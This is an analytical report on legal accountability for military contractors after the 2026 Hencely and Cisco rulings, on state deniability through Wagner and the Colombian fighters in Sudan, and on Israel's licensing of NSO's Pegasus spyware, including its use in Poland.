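The preemption rule from *Saleh* was overturned six weeks after CACI lost its appeal, in a case about a suicide bombing at the US air base at Bagram in Afghanistan. In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative who worked on the base for a subcontractor of the American logistics company Fluor, blew himself up, killing five people and wounding 17. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had tried to question him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The army held Fluor primarily responsible. Fluor's supervisors had let Nayeb take tools he did not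 need for his job, and he used them to build the bomb. On the day of the attack, nobody noticed he was missing for nearly an hour.

Hencely sued under South Carolina law, and the lower courts dismissed the case as preempted. On 22 April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated it by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that no statute or constitutional provision barred the suit, and that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the very thing at issue. Thomas cited an 1804 case in which a navy captain had to pay damages for seizing a Danish ship on the navy secretary's orders, because the orders exceeded the president's authority. In 2008 the Defense Department had told contractors not to expect protection from liability for their own negligence.

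Justice Samuel Alito's dissent is partly persuasive. The military knew that Nayeb had once been involved with the Taliban and approved him anyway, as part of a policy of hiring Afghans. Fluor will probably blame that decision, so a jury may end up judging it. But that risk supports limits on evidence or a new statute more than it supports immunity, especially when the army had found that the company broke its rules.

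The decision also overrides the rule in the Washington appeals court, which had decided *Saleh*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor … Are Not Preempted* (2026). A contractor can still claim preemption for conduct that was really the military's own, but it must now show "a close link" between that conduct and a specific federal policy, as a lawyer puts it in Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*. The plaintiffs in *Saleh* would have had a much better chance under this test, but their case ended long before the decision.

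### The Alien Tort Statute and *Cisco*

The CACI verdict depended on a different law, the Alien Tort Statute of 1789. It gives federal courts jurisdiction over suits by foreigners for wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations". Congress passed it after a French diplomat was assaulted in Philadelphia and a New York constable entered the Dutch ambassador's house to arrest a servant. The legislators probably had in mind the three offences that the English jurist William Blackstone had listed: violating safe conducts, infringing the rights of ambassadors, and piracy.

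The Alien Tort Statute was rarely used until 1980, when an appeals court let a Paraguayan family sue over a relative's torture and death. It gives federal courts jurisdiction but does not define who may sue for what. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court let judges recognize claims in rare cases. A plaintiff had to show that a rule of international law was as widely accepted and clearly defined as the three offenses Blackstone had identified, and that it would be prudent for a court to allow the suit. Later rulings required a substantial connection to the United States and excluded foreign companies as defendants.

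The case against CACI survived even these limits. In March the judges in Richmond found that the United States had controlled Abu Ghraib as completely as it controls Guantánamo Bay or, alternatively, that no sovereign state had governed the prison, which made it comparable to the high seas. They added that CACI had hired staff in the United States and had tried to cover up abuse from there.

The U.S. Supreme Court ended this line of cases on 23 June 2026 with *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). Members of the Falun Gong religious movement had accused the American technology company Cisco of building a surveillance system that helped China find and torture them. The justices ruled six to three that courts may not create any new claims under the statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's main reasons were that such suits interfere with foreign policy and that only Congress should decide who can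 sue. The majority did not disturb the assumption that suits over Blackstone's three offences are possible. The decision benefits companies that sell surveillance tools as much as military contractors, but it does not affect suits under other statutes, such as WhatsApp's hacking case against the spyware maker NSO.

Barrett also argued that Congress had already provided a remedy in the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. Against this, the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (2026) cites the House committee's report on that act, in which the committee wrote that the older statute "should remain intact". Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. The foreign-policy argument is also weak when applied to CACI, an American company working for the US government in a US-run prison. But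 the argument about Congress's role applies to any defendant, and it was enough to decide CACI's case too.

The three Iraqis then argued that their claims could still proceed because torture for profit, without a sovereign's authority and outside any foreign state's jurisdiction, corresponds to piracy. In March, the judges in Richmond had called CACI's people "modern-day pirates" (Transnational Litigation Blog, *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I*, 2026). CACI Premier Technology (2026) replied that resembling pirates did not make them pirates. It added that *Cisco* had rejected claims based on torture, which could not have happened if torture counted as piracy.

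The same three judges threw out the verdict on 28 August in the Fourth Circuit's *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026). Judge Marvin Quattlebaum, who had dissented in March, added that piracy means robbery at sea and that the plaintiffs had never claimed it. The judges did not revisit the jury's findings about what CACI's employees had done. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026) quotes Salah Al-Ejaili, the journalist among the plaintiffs, as saying that the jury's belief in the plaintiffs was "the most important part of the case".

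### What a victim can still do

A new victim's best chance in the United States is now an ordinary injury suit under state law. The reverse was true in early 2026, when *Saleh* blocked such suits in important courts and the Alien Tort Statute was still available. *Hencely* helps victims most when the contractor broke its instructions, because a contractor that did exactly what the government validly asked is still protected.

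Foreign plaintiffs face further obstacles. Hencely was an American soldier, and both sides in his case accepted South Carolina law, but a court might judge a foreign victim's claim under the law of the country where the injury happened. If that country has granted contractors immunity, as Order 17 did, the claim could fail. Filing deadlines are also short, often two or three years, and a victim may still be in detention or a war zone when they pass. The court dismissed the three Iraqis' case "without prejudice", so they could in principle sue again, but a state-law claim over events in 2003 would almost certainly come too late.

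Other American statutes offer victims little help. The Torture Victim Protection Act covers torture under the authority of a foreign nation, so it does not cover a contractor working for the United States. It also allows suits only against individuals, and *Cisco* ruled out claims against those who merely aid torture. Federal trafficking law lets victims sue, but for abuses such as forced labour. The US government is generally immune from suits over injuries abroad.

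Victims can also sue in the country where the abuse happened, unless an agreement prevents it, or in another country where the company has assets. Some receive settlements, as in 2012, when the successor to Titan's business agreed to pay $5.28 million to 71 former detainees, most of them held at Abu Ghraib. *Cisco* will make such settlements rarer, because companies settled partly to avoid a trial under the Alien Tort Statute. The Montreux Document restates states' duty to investigate and provide remedies, but it is not binding and nobody can sue under it.

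Criminal prosecution under MEJA remains possible, and the torture and war crimes statutes also cover Americans abroad. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and victims cannot force it to act. Congress still has not passed a law that clearly covers every federal contractor. For civil suits, the Congressional Research Service lists options ranging from barring suits over combat activities to confirming that contractors can be sued when they break their contracts, but none would restore the claim on which the three Iraqis won.

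## The Wagner Group and the Colombian fighters in Sudan: deniability as a reason to use companies

The United States never denied hiring Blackwater or CACI, and the disputes over their abuses were about which court could hold them to account. But Russia denied for years any link to the Wagner Group, which fought for it in Ukraine, Syria and Africa. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) still denies any part in sending Colombian veterans to Sudan, where they have fought beside the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with the national army. In both cases a company stood between the government and the fighters, and the usual explanation is that the government wanted to be able to deny responsibility.

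### What a denial is for

The idea of plausible deniability goes back to 1948, when the US National Security Council ordered that secret operations be planned so that the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" if anyone uncovered them. This requires an intermediary who hides the government's orders and payments, and a cover story that outsiders cannot easily disprove. A military company can provide both, since a private businessman can pay its men and they can pass for oil-field guards or instructors.

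A government may want to deny its role for at least three reasons: to avoid legal responsibility before courts and the UN, to keep a rival government from retaliating, or to hide casualties from voters. A denial can fail with one of these audiences and still work with another. For example, a court needs proof, while a rival government may know the truth and prefer not to act on it.

The political scientist Austin Carson examined the second motive in *Secret Wars* (2018). During the Korean War, Soviet pilots flew fighters with Chinese or North Korean markings against American aircraft. American intelligence detected them, but the US government kept quiet because publicity would have increased pressure at home to strike back at the Soviet Union. Carson concludes that rivals sometimes collude to keep an intervention secret. A denial can work even if the other government knows it is false, as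 long as it lets that government's leaders avoid a public demand for retaliation.

Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich go further in *Grey is the New Black* (2018), arguing that many covert operations were open secrets and that even "implausible" deniability has its uses. A state can display its power without formally admitting involvement, and other governments find it harder to agree on a response. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since a denial counts as useful whether or not anyone believes it. The test is whether other governments behaved differently because of the denial.

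### When a company's acts count as the state's

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its army and police do. Article 8 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts widely treat as customary law, extends this to some private groups. A group's conduct counts as the state's if the group was in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out that conduct.

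Courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over an armed group to be responsible for its acts. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) set a demanding standard in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels and helped choose their targets. The judges held that this support did not make the United States responsible for the contras' abuses, because nobody had shown that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place.

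The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser standard for organised armed groups in the *Tadić* case (1999). It required only overall control, which means that the state helps to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military activity as well as paying or equipping it. The state need not have ordered the particular crime. In 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the ICJ rejected this test for state responsibility, but accepted that it might be suitable for the separate question of whether a war is international.

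Under the effective-control test, a government can more easily avoid responsibility if it pays a company and flies the company's men to the front but leaves the methods to their commander. The overall-control test would hold such a government responsible, but it could also make a state responsible for crimes it never ordered and may have forbidden.

Even under the stricter test, a state remains responsible for its own acts. The ICJ found that the United States had broken international law by arming and training the contras, although it did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States. Under other rules, a state is responsible for the acts of a group that depends on it completely, and for conduct that it later adopts as its own. A denial therefore has no legal force in itself and helps a state only while nobody can prove the facts.

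### Wagner before the mutiny

Wagner fought in eastern Ukraine from 2014 and in Syria from 2015. It trained at Molkino in southern Russia, beside the base of a military intelligence brigade, even though Russian law made no provision for military companies and the criminal code punishes anyone who recruits or finances mercenaries or serves as one. Prosecutors used this law against two organisers of the Slavonic Corps, a firm that sent some 260 Russians to Syria in 2013, and a Moscow court sentenced them to three years in prison. Dmitry Utkin, who had served with the Slavonic Corps, went on to command Wagner, and nobody prosecuted him.

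Wagner's illegality probably suited the Kremlin. Officials could say no such company existed, and Wagner's members knew they could go to prison if they lost official protection. Its owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, a catering businessman with large state contracts, sued journalists who linked him to the group. He did not admit founding it until September 2022.

The most serious test of the denial came near the Syrian town of Khasham on the night of 7 February 2018. About 500 pro-government fighters, including many Wagner men, attacked a position where some 40 American troops were working with Kurdish-led forces. Russian officers told the US military, over a telephone line the two militaries used to avoid clashes, that the attackers were not theirs. American aircraft and artillery then bombarded the force for about three hours. American estimates of the dead ranged from about 100 to 300, and the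 number of Russians among them remains disputed.

Moscow first said that five Russians might have died. It later said that several dozen citizens of Russia and other former Soviet states had been killed or wounded, but insisted that none were servicemen. The US defence secretary, James Mattis, told the Senate that he ordered the force to be "annihilated" after the Russian command assured the US that the fighters were not Russia's.

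This fits Carson's theory well. American forces could destroy the attackers without officially fighting Russia, and Russia had no dead soldiers to avenge. But the two governments might have avoided a war anyway. When Turkey shot down a Russian military jet in 2015, Russia could not disown the pilot, but it responded with economic sanctions rather than war. The denial at Khasham made restraint easier, but it left Wagner's men without Russian protection.

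It also limited what Russians learned about the losses. A 2015 presidential decree had made military deaths in peacetime "special operations" a state secret, and contractors' deaths were not counted in the army's figures. Families and journalists had to piece together who had died at Khasham.

In Africa, Wagner combined fighting with business. It arrived in Sudan in 2017, and a Prigozhin company obtained gold-mining rights there. In 2018 it entered the Central African Republic, where its men were officially instructors and companies linked to it gained gold and diamond concessions. In Libya, it backed commander Khalifa Haftar's attack on the capital, Tripoli, despite a UN arms embargo. In Mozambique, it lost men to jihadists in 2019 and withdrew within months.

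Mali's military government hired Wagner in 2021 for a reported $10.8 million a month. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Mali had approached a private company and that this had nothing to do with the Russian state. In March 2022, according to UN human rights investigators, Malian troops and "foreign military personnel" killed at least 500 people in the village of Moura.

### The mutiny and Africa Corps

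Wagner grew largest after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when Russia had the least need for deniability. Prigozhin recruited about 50,000 prisoners and sent them into the battle for Bakhmut, where, by his own account, 20,000 Wagner fighters died. He publicly accused the defence ministry of withholding ammunition.

In June 2023 the ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it. Prigozhin refused, and on 23 June his men began a mutiny. They seized the army's headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, shot down several aircraft and drove towards Moscow before he called them back the next day. This was an extreme case of the principal–agent problem, since the state had built up a force whose men obeyed its owner.

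On 27 June Putin said that the state had fully funded Wagner and had spent 86 billion roubles (about $1 billion) on pay and bonuses over the previous year. The statement ended the claim that Wagner was a private venture, but it did not settle whether Russia was responsible for the group's crimes, because the ICJ had held in *Nicaragua* that even heavy funding does not amount to effective control. In July Putin told the newspaper Kommersant that Wagner "does not exist", because Russia had no law on private military organisations.

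Prigozhin and Utkin died in a plane crash that August. The defence ministry then formed Africa Corps, recruited many Wagner veterans and sent officials to reassure Wagner's African clients. Africa Corps reached Burkina Faso and Niger in 2024 and took over from Wagner in Mali in June 2025. Habtom had expected state-owned companies to be easier to command, and thought an explicit link with the state could also reassure foreign clients worried about Wagner's standing. He also saw a risk that Western governments, if they listed Wagner as a terrorist organisation, might treat an openly linked Russia as a sponsor of terrorism. Britain listed Wagner in September 2023, but the listing did not lead Western governments to treat Russia that way.

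Africa Corps has had a difficult 2026 in Mali. The al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM, which had imposed a fuel blockade on the capital, joined Tuareg separatists in a coordinated offensive. The defence minister, Sadio Camara, was killed during the fighting. Africa Corps lost momentum that April and has since stepped up its air strikes and introduced a new type of suicide drone, according to The Straits Times' *Russia's Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase* (2026). In October the Malian army retook the northern town of Kidal. The separatists attributed their withdrawal to Russian air power, according to allAfrica's *Mali Army Retakes Kidal With Russian Support* (2026).

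Lou Osbourn of the research group All Eyes on Wagner estimates in allAfrica's *Mali Remains Strategic for Russia Despite Heavy Losses, Investigator Says* (2026) that Russia has lost more than 10 percent of its force in Mali, but she does not expect it to leave. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), an article from the Ivorian outlet Fratmat, notes that these losses are no longer denied. Garofalo (2026), in *Mounting Insurgent Pressure Tests Russia's Africa Corps Strategy in Mali*, sees no proof that Russia is losing its military position but finds that it struggles to turn firepower into lasting control of territory. He adds that setbacks affect Moscow's credibility more directly now that the state controls the force.

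### The Colombians in Darfur

In November 2024, fighters allied with the Sudanese army ambushed a convoy from Libya in the North Darfur desert and filmed a Colombian veteran's documents, including a passport. The convoy also carried Bulgarian mortar shells that the manufacturer had sold to the UAE's armed forces.

Human Rights Watch's *From Bogotá to El Fasher*, published in May 2026, reconstructs how Colombian fighters reached Sudan. A4SI, an employment agency in Bogotá, recruited retired soldiers from August 2024. Global Security Services Group (GSSG), an Abu Dhabi security company, then appears to have hired and paid them. The researchers interviewed two deployed contractors. One had signed up to guard oil installations and did not know he was going to Sudan, while the other knew he was going to a war.

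The documents support this. One man's employment offer from GSSG listed his job as security guard and his workplace as Libya, but a roster placed him in a 26-man combat platoon with machine-gunners and anti-drone operators. He had also signed a confidentiality agreement that threatened him with liability under Emirati civil and criminal law if he talked. On 24 August 2024, in Benghazi, Libya, all 26 men signed forms that let GSSG pay them through a company in Panama.

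All the routes Human Rights Watch documented passed through the UAE. The second contractor flew from Colombia to Bosaso in Somalia and then to Abu Dhabi, where nobody stamped his passport and a bus took his group to a military base at Ghiyathi. He trained there for about 20 days under men he thought were Emiratis, then flew to Darfur through Chad. A screenshot of his phone's location shows him inside the Ghiyathi base. Another contractor posted a video of himself jogging in what appears to be a second Emirati military facility, at Al Wathba.

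GSSG is close to the Emirati state. According to corporate records obtained by The Sentry, an investigative organisation, the secretary general of the presidential court founded the company in 2016 and transferred his shares the next year to a business partner, Mohamed Hamdan al-Zaabi, who still runs it. Its website used to list three ministries as clients and called GSSG the government's only private provider of armed security. In 2024 it trained soldiers in Uganda, whose army spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had presented itself as acting for the Emirati government.

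The Colombians served as infantry, gunners, drone operators and instructors. One told Human Rights Watch that many of the recruits he trained near Nyala, the RSF's main base in Darfur, were "young children". Others fought at El Fasher, the last major city in Darfur outside RSF control, which fell in October 2025 after an 18-month siege. RSF fighters then killed large numbers of civilians. Six residents reported seeing foreigners, whom Human Rights Watch believes were Colombians, at sites of mass killings. One witness said they stood by while RSF men shot people, including people with disabilities.

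The UN panel of experts on Sudan reached similar conclusions. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the panel's July report found that Colombians had helped to plan operations during the siege. It also called estimates of 1,500 to 2,000 Colombians credible, while Human Rights Watch had used a figure of at least 300. In early November the panel sent the Security Council a confidential update, which soon leaked to journalists. WardheerNews' *Leaked UN report 'establishes conclusively' that UAE hired Colombian mercenaries* (2026), reposted from Middle East Eye, describes the update as conclusive proof that the UAE hired the men. allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026), an Addis Standard article based on The New York Times, names GSSG as the principal recruiter. The details in both accounts concern the company, so the state's role still has to be inferred.

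That inference is strong on whether Emirati officials knew about the fighters, but weaker on whether they commanded them. Emirati law requires security companies to coordinate with the authorities, and a private firm could hardly move foreign fighters through military bases and around border controls without official help. But training and transport alone would not meet the ICJ's test of effective control. On 7 December 2026, Human Rights Watch published new evidence from contractors and former RSF officers. *UAE trained Colombian mercenaries, RSF fighters in Sudan war* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that Emirati authorities trained Colombians to use drones and at times sent them and RSF officers instructions for military operations over an encrypted messaging app.

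Instructions satisfy Article 8, but to make the UAE responsible for a particular massacre, an investigator would have to tie those instructions to the operation in which it happened. The UN arms embargo on Darfur requires less proof, because it obliges states to prevent the supply of weapons and weapons training from their territory to armed groups there. The UAE could therefore be at fault under the embargo even if GSSG had acted alone.

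The UAE rejects all these allegations. In November 2025 it denied giving "any form of support to either warring party", and in a letter included in the panel's update it said it took allegations about mercenaries very seriously. In December 2026 its foreign ministry told Reuters it had not received the new report and could not respond to specific allegations. GSSG had not answered Human Rights Watch's questions when the May report appeared.

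### Whom the United States sanctioned

The United States first sanctioned the recruitment network on 9 December 2025. The sanctions freeze any assets that those listed hold under American jurisdiction and generally forbid Americans to do business with them. A second round followed on 17 April 2026.

| | People | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Álvaro Quijano, a retired Colombian officer living in the UAE; his wife, Claudia Oliveros; Mateo Duque; Mónica Muñoz | A4SI; Global Staffing, the Panamanian intermediary; Maine Global Corp, which handled payroll; San Bendito |
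| April 2026 | José Libardo Quijano Torres; José Oscar García Batte; Omar García Batte | Fénix, which replaced A4SI; Global Qowa Al-Basheria, another recruiter |
| In neither round | Mohamed Hamdan al-Zaabi; any Emirati official | GSSG |

The first announcement, U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Transnational Network Recruiting Colombians to Fight in Sudan’s Civil War*, refers several times to "the company hiring the Colombian fighters" without naming it. The Treasury probably knew the name. It had traced bank transfers worth millions of dollars involving the company, and The Sentry had publicly named GSSG and al-Zaabi the month before, in a list of suggested sanctions targets that also included Quijano, Oliveros and A4SI. The Treasury sanctioned the Colombians on that list but not the Emiratis.

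The United States may have lacked evidence it could use publicly, or it may have wanted to spare an ally. The second reason seems more likely, because Washington needed the cooperation of the UAE, one of the four governments behind the September 2025 peace plan that the announcement cites. The United States had sanctioned seven companies in the UAE in January 2025, but those belonged to the RSF.

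Sanctions on the recruiters also came late. Quijano and Oliveros opened Fénix in February 2025, ten months before the U.S. Treasury listed A4SI, and the Treasury added Fénix only 14 months after it opened (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Recruitment Network Enabling War in Sudan, Calls for Humanitarian Truce*). An employment agency needs little more than a website and a list of contacts, so its owners can replace it far more easily than GSSG could replace its licences and government clients. There had been three rounds of related sanctions by December 2026, according to *How Colombian Fighters Ended Up in Sudan's War* (Diarra, 2026).

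### Would they have hired anyway?

Deniability is only one possible reason to hire these fighters. If a government hires the same kind of men when it has nothing to hide, it must have another reason for at least some of the hiring.

The UAE did this in Yemen, where it joined the war openly in 2015 but still sent hundreds of Colombians. The country has only about a million citizens, and when a single missile attack killed dozens of its soldiers that September, it held three days of national mourning. Using Colombians spared it such losses. They were also cheap, and Habtom notes that they had gained experience fighting the FARC guerrillas. A4SI advertised pay of $2,500 to $3,000, presumably a month, for drone pilots. Colombian soldiers retire young and get little help afterwards, so recruiters have plenty of candidates. According to the Treasury, García Batte supplied men to both sides of the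 war in Ukraine.

Cost and manpower therefore explain why the UAE would want Colombians, but not why the arrangement was secret. Some of the secrecy protected the recruiters, since a false job description helps to fill posts and the Treasury thinks the Panamanian company was used partly to reduce A4SI's legal exposure. But only a state can let foreigners in without stamping their passports and house them on its bases, and those steps would make little sense just to save money.

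How well deniability explains Russia's use of Wagner varies by war. In Syria and Libya, where Russia risked clashing with American troops or breaching a UN embargo, deniability is the best explanation. At Bakhmut, Russia was openly at war and needed men, and Prigozhin could offer convicts a pardon for six months at the front. In Mali, Africa Corps now openly does much of what Wagner did, which suggests that Russia no longer needed deniability there.

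Private profit explains why Prigozhin wanted African contracts and how poor governments could pay for them, but not why Russia's army supplied and transported an illegal company. The commercial side also outlasted Prigozhin. allAfrica's *What Russia’s Africa Corps Is Actually Doing in Mali* (2026) relays a report that Africa Corps escorts fuel convoys to Mali's capital in exchange for mining concessions and gold-refining deals.

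### What an unbelieved denial still buys

Sudan's government does not believe the UAE, and in March 2025 it took the UAE to the ICJ, accusing it of complicity in genocide. It cut diplomatic relations that May. The judges removed the case from their list without examining the evidence, because the UAE had joined the Genocide Convention with a reservation that barred the court from hearing disputes about it. The reservation would have given the UAE the same legal protection if it had sent its own army.

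The denial has been more useful with friendly governments. Human Rights Watch found that the United States, Britain and EU members know of the evidence but mostly condemn unnamed "external backers". In both of its announcements, the Treasury likewise urged "external actors" to stop supporting the two sides. As in Korea, other governments help maintain the fiction. Western governments are protecting a valuable relationship, and an admission by the UAE would make it harder for them to keep selling it weapons. Carson's explanation for Korea, fear of escalation, does not fit here because nobody expects a war between the United States and the UAE.

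Secrecy at the UN also helps preserve deniability. The panel's July report remained unpublished after Bahrain objected, allegedly at the UAE's request, though the UAE disputes this. The November update was also meant to stay confidential, but it leaked while the Emirati diplomat Lana Nusseibeh was a candidate for UN secretary-general. Its findings have become an argument against her candidacy.

Deniability is also harder to maintain when the hired men carry phones. Much of Human Rights Watch's best evidence came from contractors who filmed their barracks, posted videos from airfields or left their location services on. A government can discipline its own soldiers for this. GSSG had its confidentiality agreement, but a company suing a fighter for disclosing his work in Darfur would have to admit he worked there.

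## NSO Group and Israel: export licences as a tool of diplomacy

Israel's defence ministry approves every foreign customer of NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the phone spyware Pegasus, so Israel cannot deny any connection to the company as Russia could for years with Wagner. Reporters have linked several of these approvals to diplomatic deals. Israel has had much less control over how customers used Pegasus, and an investigation in Poland has produced unusually detailed official evidence about one customer.

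### How a Pegasus sale works

NSO is named after its founders, Niv Karmi, Shalev Hulio and Omri Lavie. Hulio and Lavie were childhood friends who did their military training together, according to Forbidden Stories' *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group*. An earlier company of theirs let phone companies' technicians take control of a customer's handset, with permission, to repair it. By Hulio's account, a European intelligence service then asked the two men whether they could take control of phones without permission. Robinson's *How Israel's Pegasus Spyware Stoked Surveillance Debate* credits former Israeli intelligence operatives with developing Pegasus.

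At first Israel had no policy on exporting such a product. Ronen Bergman, a New York Times reporter who has covered NSO since its early days, described what happened next to Varadarajan of the Indian news site The Wire in 2022. NSO's chairman, the retired general Avigdor Ben-Gal, volunteered to put the company under Israel's defence-export rules, which he expected the ministry to impose soon anyway. The licence for Mexico, an early customer, came only after NSO had negotiated the deal. Since then, by Bergman's account, a sale has gone through five steps:

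1. The defence ministry gives NSO general permission to sell abroad.
2. NSO obtains a marketing licence for one particular agency. It needs this even to demonstrate Pegasus, and the licence specifies what it may show.
3. If the agency wants to buy, NSO applies for an export licence. The head of the agency signs a one-page certificate promising the Israeli ministry to use Pegasus only against terrorism and organised crime, and not to pass it on without written permission.
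4. NSO's engineers install and test the system at the agency, and return from time to time to maintain it.
5. NSO keeps the system supplied with new exploits.

The price depends largely on how many phones the client can monitor at once. Bergman recalled that India's limit was between 10 and 50. An operator who reached the limit could drop one phone to add another, so even a small licence could cover hundreds of people over several years.

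### Who decides

The *Defense Export Control Law, 5766-2007* (2007) allows the state to control exports for reasons of national security, foreign relations, international obligations and other vital interests. Using licences for diplomacy is therefore one of the law's stated purposes, and the Defense Export Control Agency (DECA), the defence ministry's licensing body, mentions "political considerations" in its *Message from Director*. The law does not list human rights among its reasons, although officials may consider who the buyer is and how it plans to use the product.

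The director general of the defence ministry or the head of DECA formally decides. A committee of officials from the defence and foreign ministries and the security services, which can include the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, advises them. If the foreign ministry objects to a marketing licence and the others disagree, the dispute goes up through both ministries and finally to a committee of cabinet ministers. For an export licence, DECA only has to consult the foreign ministry. The foreign ministry's best chance to stop a sale therefore comes at the marketing stage, before NSO has shown the customer anything. In practice, Bergman said, the prime minister and the national security adviser usually take part directly in decisions on Pegasus.

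DECA can add conditions to a licence at any time. NSO may contest a suspension or revocation, but it cannot dispute the state's security or foreign-policy reasons. Exporting without a licence carries up to three years in prison, or five in severe cases. NSO must also report every year on its customers and their use of the product. If a licence specifies a use, NSO must not let the customer change that use without a further licence. NSO could hardly fulfil that duty without knowing what its customers do with Pegasus, yet it has always said that it does not know.

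### Licences granted and refused

The best-known case is Saudi Arabia. By Bergman's account, NSO received a licence to sell there in 2017 and lost it after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in October 2018. NSO soon got the licence back, under pressure from Israeli officials. The defence ministry ended it again in October 2020. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman then angrily telephoned Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, who ordered the ministry to renew it. The foreign ministry agreed, although it was run by a party other than Netanyahu's. Saudi Arabia had recently opened its airspace to Israeli flights to the Gulf, and Israel did not want to lose that access.

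*NSO Group had 'full access' to data collected through spyware* (Smalley, 2026) gives a slightly different version, in which NSO paused the contract after the murder and Israeli officials pressed it to resume. Bergman's version relies largely on unnamed sources. Hulio has denied that Pegasus played any part in the murder. Researchers have found Pegasus on the phones of people close to Khashoggi, but nobody has shown that it was on his own phone.

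Bergman and his colleague Mark Mazzetti reported in the New York Times that Israel let the United Arab Emirates buy Pegasus in 2013 to repair relations after Mossad agents killed a Hamas commander in Dubai. The Emirates and Bahrain, another Pegasus customer, established diplomatic relations with Israel in 2020. Pegasus may have helped, but both countries also shared Israel's hostility to Iran and hoped for American favours. India bought Pegasus in 2017 as part of an arms package worth about $2 billion. The spyware accounted for only tens of millions of dollars, but Bergman said India particularly wanted it because nobody else sold anything comparable.

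Hungary's purchase of Pegasus is better documented than the reason for it. Direkt36's *Hungarian journalists and critics of Orbán were targeted with Pegasus* connects the purchase to meetings between the Israeli and Hungarian governments in 2017 and 2018, citing a former security officer in Hungarian intelligence. A former NSO employee confirmed that Hungary was a customer. VSquare, citing three sources, reports that a parliamentary committee voted unanimously to exempt an unnamed spyware system from public procurement. In November 2021, a senior member of the governing party admitted that the interior ministry had bought Pegasus.

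Israel has also reportedly refused licences for diplomatic reasons. Bergman and Mazzetti reported in March 2022 that it had blocked a sale to Ukraine for fear of angering Russia, whose forces in Syria could obstruct Israeli air strikes there. They also reported that Estonia had obtained Pegasus, but that Israel had then forbidden it to target Russian phone numbers. Both reports relied on unnamed people who knew of the discussions. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, has since described a similar restriction on the record, saying that Poland's contract excluded numbers from Russia, Belarus and North Korea (Węgrowski 2026, *Pegasus poza pełną kontrolą CBA*).

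In November 2021, about three weeks after the United States blacklisted NSO, the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that Israel had cut the list of countries to which its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. The new list left out Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Morocco, Mexico, Hungary and Poland. The defence ministry did not publish the list. In December it published a stricter declaration for customers to sign, under which criticising a government is not in itself terrorism.

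Claims that Israel granted a particular licence in return for a particular favour rest mostly on unnamed officials and suggestive timing. There is much stronger evidence that Israel uses export licences for diplomacy in general, because foreign relations are a factor in licensing decisions under Israeli law and according to the country's export agency.

### Poland's use of Pegasus

Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau (CBA) bought Pegasus in 2017, when the conservative Law and Justice party (PiS) was in power. It paid more than 30 million zlotys (about $8 million at the time), including 25 million zlotys from a fund for crime victims. Prosecutors allege that the authorities used Pegasus against 578 people between November 2017 and December 2022. The targets included the head of the opposition's 2019 election campaign and Roman Giertych, Donald Tusk's lawyer. The University of Toronto's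 Citizen Lab found that Pegasus had run on Giertych's phone at least 18 times in the last four months of 2019.

*Israeli producer had access to data harvested by Poland using Pegasus spyware* (Notes from Poland, 2026) reports that PiS maintains that courts approved the surveillance and that the targets were legitimate suspects. Magdalena Sroka, who chaired the parliamentary inquiry, replies in *Ściśle tajna opinia ws. Pegasusa ujawniona* (WP Wiadomości, 2026) that the authorities misled the courts and aimed Pegasus at judges and prosecutors rather than spies and terrorists. Prosecutors had recognised 44 people as victims by December 2026, according to *Pegasus scandal in Poland* (Monroy, 2026). Both sides could be partly right, since some of the other 534 targets may well have been ordinary criminal suspects.

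The number of new targets reached 162 in 2021 and fell to nine in 2022, after Poland dropped off Israel's list. Losing the licence probably explains much of this fall, but Citizen Lab had also exposed the first Polish cases in December 2021, which would have made the CBA more cautious.

Prosecutors have charged nine people. They include former heads of the CBA, the domestic security agency (ABW), military counterintelligence and the police, according to The Hacker News' *Poland’s PM Says NSO Group Had Full Access to Data* (2026). Notes from Poland's *Poland charges former security chiefs over use of Pegasus spyware* (2026) reports that the former heads of the ABW and military counterintelligence are accused of approving Pegasus despite knowing of legal shortcomings, and that both deny wrongdoing. The parliamentary inquiry has asked prosecutors to look into 11 further suspected offences.

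### What NSO could see

The investigation also raised the question of whether NSO could read what its customer collected. Experts from the ABW examined the system, and on 12 October 2026 the National Prosecutor's Office published their main findings in *Opinie biegłych ABW dotyczące bezpieczeństwa i funkcjonowania systemu Pegasus*. The CBA had not run Pegasus entirely on its own computers. *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government* (Smalley, 2026) reports that NSO alone controlled the server that infected phones. The stolen data then left Poland through a chain of servers in several countries. The Hacker News reports that NSO managed this network and that the CBA had no control over it. The network also helped the CBA, because a victim who discovered the spyware could not easily trace it to Warsaw.

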